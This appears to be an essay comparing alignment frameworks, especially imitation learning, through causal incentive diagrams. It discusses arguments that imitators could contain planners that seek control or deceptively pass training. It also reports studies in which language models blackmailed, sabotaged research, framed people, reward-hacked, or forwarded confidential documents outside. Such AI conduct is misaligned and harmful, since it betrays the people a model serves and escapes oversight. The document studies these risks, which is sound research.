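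In comprehensive AI services, each service has its own decision and reward, so it gains from influencing the others only if that influence affects its own reward. An imitator could be one of these services. Drexler (2019), who proposed the framework in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that optimising advice for results favours advice that manipulates the client's decisions. Optimising for results *given* what the client decides need not have that effect.

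| Framework | Role of the human | Source of reward | What the agent can gain by influencing | Can it exceed the human? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Demonstrates | Match with the human's action | Only its own answer, if the human doesn't see it first | Mainly in speed and consistency |
| Reinforcement learning | Writes the reward function | State of the world | The world, and the reward function if the agent can change it | Yes |
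| Current-reward-function optimization | Writes and may correct the reward function | States scored by the present function | The world, and later reward functions if it plans around its own correction | Yes |
| Reward modeling | Gives feedback | A learned model's score | The world and the feedback | Yes, if judging is easier than doing |
| CIRL | Acts alongside the agent | The human's true preferences | The world and the human's actions | Yes |
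| Debate | Judges | The verdict | The judge's opinion | Yes, if lies are hard to defend |
| Supervised IDA | Splits questions and combines answers | Match with the assisted human's answer | Only its own answer, within a round | Yes, if hard questions split into easier ones |
| Comprehensive AI services | Sets goals and guides services | Each service's own task | Whatever its own reward depends on | Yes, as a whole system |

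### What the graph cannot separate

Approval-directed agents don't have their own row because they can share the imitation diagram. If S stands for how the user would rate every possible action in a situation, by standards the agent can't change, then the arrows are the same as for imitation and only the function inside R differs. For approval-directed agents, that function looks up the rating of the agent's action instead of checking whether the action matches the user's own.

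Suppose the support worker would rate "reply" at 3 out of 10 for an unusual request, "escalate" at 7 and "promise a full refund" at 9, but would never promise a refund. An approval-directed agent that searches for the best rating will promise refunds. An imitator that samples from the worker's habits will escalate 80% of the time and reply otherwise. This is Ryan Carey's distinction between optimising and drawing from the range of human actions, which the diagrams' arrows don't show. *Imitation and justification*, a post by Christiano, likewise says that imitation has most of the advantages of approval and little risk of "perverse instantiation", which means satisfying a goal in a way nobody wanted, but it warns that copying a person may be harder than solving the problem.

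If we draw the user's opinion as forming after the user sees the action, the approval diagram gains an arrow from A to S and no longer matches the imitation diagram. The comparison therefore depends on how much detail we include. A reader of the frameworks paper objected online that the complicated function inside each box usually holds far more information about a system than the connections between boxes do. The reader added that dividing systems into boxes in different ways can lead to comparisons between things that aren't comparable, and gave CIRL and IDA as an example.

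Everitt replied that the frameworks themselves are already not directly comparable. CIRL is roughly the idea that the agent somehow infers preferences from actions, while IDA specifies a fairly detailed training target. This explains the mismatch but doesn't remove it. A working CIRL system would need a program for interpreting human behaviour, and its diagram might then show new things worth influencing. We can safely compare paths within one diagram, but a framework may have few paths only because nobody has specified it in detail.

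### The cost of copying people

Leike and colleagues, who include Everitt and Legg, accept that an agent imitating aligned human behaviour well enough should be aligned too. They raise four caveats:

- **Data.** Demonstrations have to come from experts, while non-experts can often give feedback.
- **Hidden thinking.** Actions may reveal little of the reasoning behind them, such as an analogy with a problem from another field.
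- **Generalisation.** An imitator must keep behaving well in new situations, and a learned reward function may carry over to them more easily than learned behaviour does.
- **Performance.** Even a perfect imitator is only as good as its source, apart from gains in speed and reliability.

They concluded that imitation was unlikely to stay competitive in the longer term. But they thought it might serve as a "stepping stone", with imitators working as research assistants on other alignment methods, and they called it a strong alternative to their own plan.

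Later work mostly accepts the performance limit and looks for ways around it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes having a model predict people more capable than any in its data, which could make it more capable than known humans but not more capable than every conceivable human. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a cautious agent that asks a human mentor for help less and less often. The agent's main advantage over an imitator is that it might significantly outperform the mentor, but only informal arguments and a toy case support this.

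The forecast has held for pure imitation among the most advanced models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement learning agents tied to a purely predictive "base policy". Developers first train a model to predict text, much of it written by people, and then train it for reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its original predictions. Imitation did become a stepping stone, but as the first stage of training the same system.

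With this kind of penalty, the best policy multiplies each action's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the action's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the base model replies to 20% of unusual requests and escalates the rest, and the reward is 1 for replying and 0 for escalating. The trained model replies 40% of the time with β = 1 and 93% of the time with β = 0.25, which places it somewhere between Carey's two cases. It never takes an action that the base model would never take, but training can make a very rare action common. If this example also included an action with an original probability of 1 in 10,000 and a reward of 3, the trained model would choose it 58% of the time with β = 0.25.

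Cohen and colleagues argue that the penalty can fail when the base policy is a Bayesian predictor. Cohen and Hutter's safety case for imitation therefore doesn't automatically extend to a model that has gone through this second stage. In the diagram, that stage brings back the reinforcement learning paths that run from the policy through whatever the reward depends on.

Researchers are still working on imitation after the first stage of training. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies methods similar to DAgger and considers learners that cannot represent the expert's policy exactly. Meanwhile, *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) reports that the success of reward-based training at improving reasoning has encouraged researchers to try such techniques during pretraining, the stage that had been closest to pure imitation.

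## What the diagram leaves out about trained imitators

### Acting "as if"

The imitation diagram describes a system in training. After deployment, usually nobody compares the imitator's answers with a demonstrator's, so the reward node no longer represents anything real. Everitt and colleagues accept this about their own diagrams, calling the utility of a policy trained offline "a kind of fiction" because its parameters are frozen at deployment and it receives no reward signal. They argue that this fiction is still useful for predicting behaviour, because the system acts *as if* it were optimizing its training reward. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which we may treat something as an agent whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well.

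A reader objected online that the assumption often fails, because even a perfect method for inferring a trained agent's goal from its behaviour would often arrive at something other than the training reward. Everitt's group called this a fair point and said they should probably weaken the claim.

The support worker from the earlier examples shows how an imitator could learn a different goal from the person it imitates. Suppose that in every recorded case the worker happened to choose the action that led to fewer complaints. A system that had learned to minimise complaints would match the worker in all of those cases and earn full reward. It would differ from the worker only in a new kind of case, such as one where the worker would accept a complaint rather than mislead the customer. The diagram has the same arrows whichever goal the system learned.

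### Whether a trained imitator is an agent

Kumar and Everitt, who co-wrote the frameworks paper, later helped develop a test for agency. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Its example is a mouse on ice that can choose the square to its left or the one to its right. The mouse reaches the square it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If the mouse instead slipped 75% of the time, choosing left would be better, and a mouse that knew this would switch. A rock that blocks a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

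Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether we include the process that made it. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. They count the training process as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but they generally don't count the frozen policy that results.

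The paper doesn't discuss imitators, but we can apply its test to the support example. Suppose a software fault makes every reply delete the customer's account. Retraining on the old record would produce the same policy as before, so training does not select the policy for its effect on customers. If we changed the scoring to reward mismatches, retraining would produce a different policy, so training does select the policy for its effect on the score.

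The result changes if the worker sees each proposal before acting and training maximizes the match rate. In the earlier example, the best policy is to always propose "reply", because the worker follows that proposal more readily. If we swap the worker's responses to the two proposals, the best policy is to always propose "escalate". Training now adapts to how the worker responds, so by this test it is trying to influence the worker.

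A frozen imitator can also pass the test by copying someone who passes it. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt when they learn that their actions have new effects. If its input included a notice about the account fault, a good imitator would stop replying, as the worker would after reading the notice. Its behaviour would change without any change to its parameters, and the new behaviour would serve the worker's goal of protecting customers, a goal that does not appear in the imitation diagram.

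Kenton and colleagues also argue that we can trust an incentive diagram only if the rule behind each non-decision variable doesn't depend on the other rules in the system. *Agent Incentives* had used a diagram to argue that a recommender system rewarded for *predicted* clicks has no incentive to change its users' opinions. But if developers fit the predictor to past clicks, a change in how recommendations sway people will change the predictions, and so the recommendations. The same graph then supports opposite conclusions, depending on how the developers built the predictor. The imitation diagram meets the condition as long as the worker's habits don't depend on the imitator's policy, which is no longer true once the worker has adjusted to earlier suggestions.

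Christiano had privately raised another doubt in 2019, about systems in which a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor acts on those estimates. If we draw only the critic as an agent, the diagram implies that the system is not trying to influence the world, although it is. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies both the critic and the actor as agents, which avoids this mistake. An imitation diagram with a single decision node could be wrong in the same way if training had produced a second decision-maker inside the imitator.

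### Planners inside imitators

David Krueger argued in a 2019 post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, that imitating people seems especially likely to produce a model that plans. People plan, so a flexible learner that predicts their decisions well should recover something close to their planning, though probably not an exact copy. If a person looks only a limited number of steps ahead, or has goals that can be fully satisfied, the imitator might learn to plan without those limits. It could then seek resources or control as a means to its ends. Krueger was unsure how much this matters. The errors might be harmless, and designers might be able to restrict the learner to models that don't plan.

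Cohen and Hutter answer Krueger and also make a more general argument. An imitator that took total control of humanity and then let people die out would be easy to distinguish from a human, since no human has ever held such control and very few would accept extinction if they did. Training pushes the imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so anyone who predicts such an outcome has to carefully justify each step leading to it.

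Cohen and Hutter examine six of these stories. In one, which they trace to a remark by Yudkowsky in 2023, a system that can imitate human planning must contain a part that can plan, and that part finds that controlling people is the best way to achieve its goals. They answer that making a plan is different from carrying it out. A planning subroutine takes in a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. Suppose it works out how to get computers manufactured by sending emails and using a bank account. No computers will be made unless something sends the emails, and nothing in the story explains why the imitator would.

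In another scenario, which Yudkowsky described in 2008, the inner part has a goal of its own. Good prediction may require choosing what to think about, and a part that makes those choices to improve accuracy might try to seize more resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that these choices have only ever affected a computation that ends when the prediction is produced. The part would see a use for seizing resources only if it had a model in which its choices also affect the outside world. Such a model is more complicated and explains the part's past no better, so it is unlikely to form.

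In the story that is hardest to dismiss, a subroutine with its own goal deceptively imitates people well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues the goal after deployment. Cohen and Hutter adapt this from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, whose examples concern reinforcement learning. They point out that during training the subroutine's only useful job would be to approve the output of the part that predicts the human. "A rock could do that," they write. Gradient descent should therefore reuse the subroutine's parameters for something that improves prediction, and a subroutine with only one acceptable choice can't prevent this. They concede that this is "not a knockdown argument", because it depends on the network's architecture. If the two parts share parameters, the case is harder to make, though they think it still holds.

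Cohen and Hutter's answer to Krueger works best for an ideal predictor, which would drop any hypothesis that didn't fit the data. In his best reply, made in an online discussion, Krueger suggested that neural networks learn more through sudden insights and fill in the exceptions later. A network might then learn to plan before it learned the human limits on planning, and be dangerous in between. Developers could avoid much of this danger by finishing training before they deploy the system.

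But a network might never learn limits that make no difference to behavior in its training data. Suppose every recorded task fits into one working day. A worker who plans only to the end of the day and a planner with no limit on how far ahead it plans could choose the same actions in all of them, and would differ only on a task that lasted for months. Cohen and Hutter would say that the unlimited planner would have acted differently even on the short tasks, since its best plan for almost any task would begin with taking over. That rules out a planner that had the opportunity to take over in the recorded situations. It is less convincing for one whose options there were as narrow as the worker's, and the most worrying case would be a system trained on such narrow data and then given long tasks.

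### Misread and hidden causes

An imitator can also fail without having any goals. The information link doesn't show which parts of its input the imitator relies on. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two identical networks that learn to drive from camera images, one of which can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both fit the recorded driving well, but the one that sees the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. The driver's braking turned the light on in the recordings, but on the road the light comes on only when the network itself brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking.

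A high match rate can hide this completely. If a driver does the same thing as in the previous frame 95% of the time, an imitator that always repeats the previous action will match the driver in 95% of frames but never brake once the car is moving freely.

De Haan and colleagues tested how including the previous action in an imitator's input affects its performance on two control tasks and three Atari games. Other imitators received random noise in place of the previous action, or just the ordinary game image. The networks and demonstrations were the same, and all the imitators predicted unseen expert actions with almost no error. Yet those that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, they played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

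The paper also reproduces driving results that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Imitators that saw the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than those that did not, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.834 compared with 0.989. But they covered a distance of only 145 compared with 269, and averaged 6.49 collisions compared with 3.38, though the collision counts varied widely. These results are from 2019 and concern networks that each learned one task, so they are weak evidence about current models.

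To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then searched for the subset that worked. Testing subsets in the environment took tens of runs on the simulated robot Hopper, while GAIL needed about 1,500. Asking the expert to help choose the subset worked on the control tasks but not on the Atari games.

In other cases, the demonstrator sees something that the imitator cannot. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes an imaginary imitator that learns to drive from drone footage. The car in front slows down half the time. The human driver sees its tail light and accelerates only when the car isn't slowing, but the footage doesn't show the light. The imitator therefore accelerates at random half the time, exactly as often as the driver, but earns half the driver's reward. Log loss would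 not reveal the problem, because 50% is the best prediction possible from the footage.

The imitation diagram can't show this loss because its only measure of success is the match. Bareinboim and colleagues add the outcome to the graph and ask when behavioural cloning performs as well as the expert. It does so if no hidden variable influences both the actions and what follows from them, and the imitator sees every recorded variable that directly influenced each action. A more general rule, the imitation backdoor condition, requires each action to pass at least one of two tests:

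- The action no longer affects the outcome once the imitator's own policy determines the later actions.
- The imitator's inputs for that action block every "backdoor" path to the outcome, meaning every path that starts with an arrow *into* the action.

The drone example fails the first test because acceleration affects the distance between the cars, and the second because the path acceleration ← front car slowing → distance stays open. If no choice of inputs passes even when the imitator may use everything that came before each action, then for any clone there is an environment that fits the graph and in which the clone does worse than the expert.

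To measure how much choosing the wrong inputs hurts a clone's performance, Bareinboim and colleagues drew 10,000 random environments for each of four graphs, all with two actions. The table gives the average gap between the clone's performance and the expert's.

| Graph | Inputs that meet the condition | Recorded direct causes of each action | All available inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
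| Second | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| Third | 0.04% | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| Fourth | None exist | 0.19% | 0.19% |

In the first graph, extra information makes the clone worse, as it did for de Haan and colleagues' drivers. In the second, to choose one of the actions, the clone needs a variable that the expert didn't use directly for it. In the third, a well-chosen second action makes up for mistakes in the first. These gaps are all small on average across random environments, but the drone example shows that a clone can do far worse in a particular one. To apply the condition, we also need to know where the hidden causes are, and nobody could list them for all the human behaviour in a language model's training data.

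### What language models learn from demonstrations

For language models, the best evidence comes from training them on demonstrations and testing them in new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, the model originally misbehaved 22% of the time. Fine-tuning it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced that rate only to 15%. The demonstrator was Claude rather than a human, but the method was still imitation.

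The researchers then produced new transcripts in which the assistant was more likely to discuss its ethics and values while resisting. Training on the best of these transcripts cut the rate to about 3%. Both datasets show the assistant resisting and fit the same diagram, so its arrows can't explain the difference. The result supports Leike and colleagues' concern that actions may reveal little of the reasoning behind them.

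The most efficient demonstrations, which looked least like the test, were conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Three million tokens (word fragments) of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the test, and the model trained on them did better in a separate audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%. Training on test-like cases also had a narrower effect in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

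Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour came from pretraining. Claude's safety training was mostly chats, so in an unfamiliar scenario the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way fiction about AI often goes. In the imitation diagram's terms, it was copying the wrong demonstrator. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

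Cohen and Hutter consider an extreme version of this, in which an imitator takes itself to be a superintelligence in a story. They answer that human authors can't write a plan that would really take over the world, so a system that imitates them couldn't either. Blackmail doesn't require such a plan, so Kutasov and colleagues' results are compatible with the claim that imitators are unlikely to cause extinction. But the results show that copying what people write can still lead to serious harm.

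Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning. But *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment from reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward and then starts to misbehave more broadly. Betley and colleagues described emergent misalignment in 2025, when they found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave in many others.

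*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests models after each of two stages of character training: supervised fine-tuning, which is a form of imitation, and then reinforcement learning based on a constitution. Neither stage produced egregious emergent misalignment. After the reinforcement learning, subtler misalignment rose to between 15.0% and 40.5% of answers, depending on the kind of rules in the constitution, compared with 1.0% for the model gpt-oss-20b. These figures include answers tagged as politically sensitive, so some of the answers counted may not be dangerous. But two of the trained models forwarded confidential documents to an outside address in a test scenario, while gpt-oss-20b declined the same prompt.
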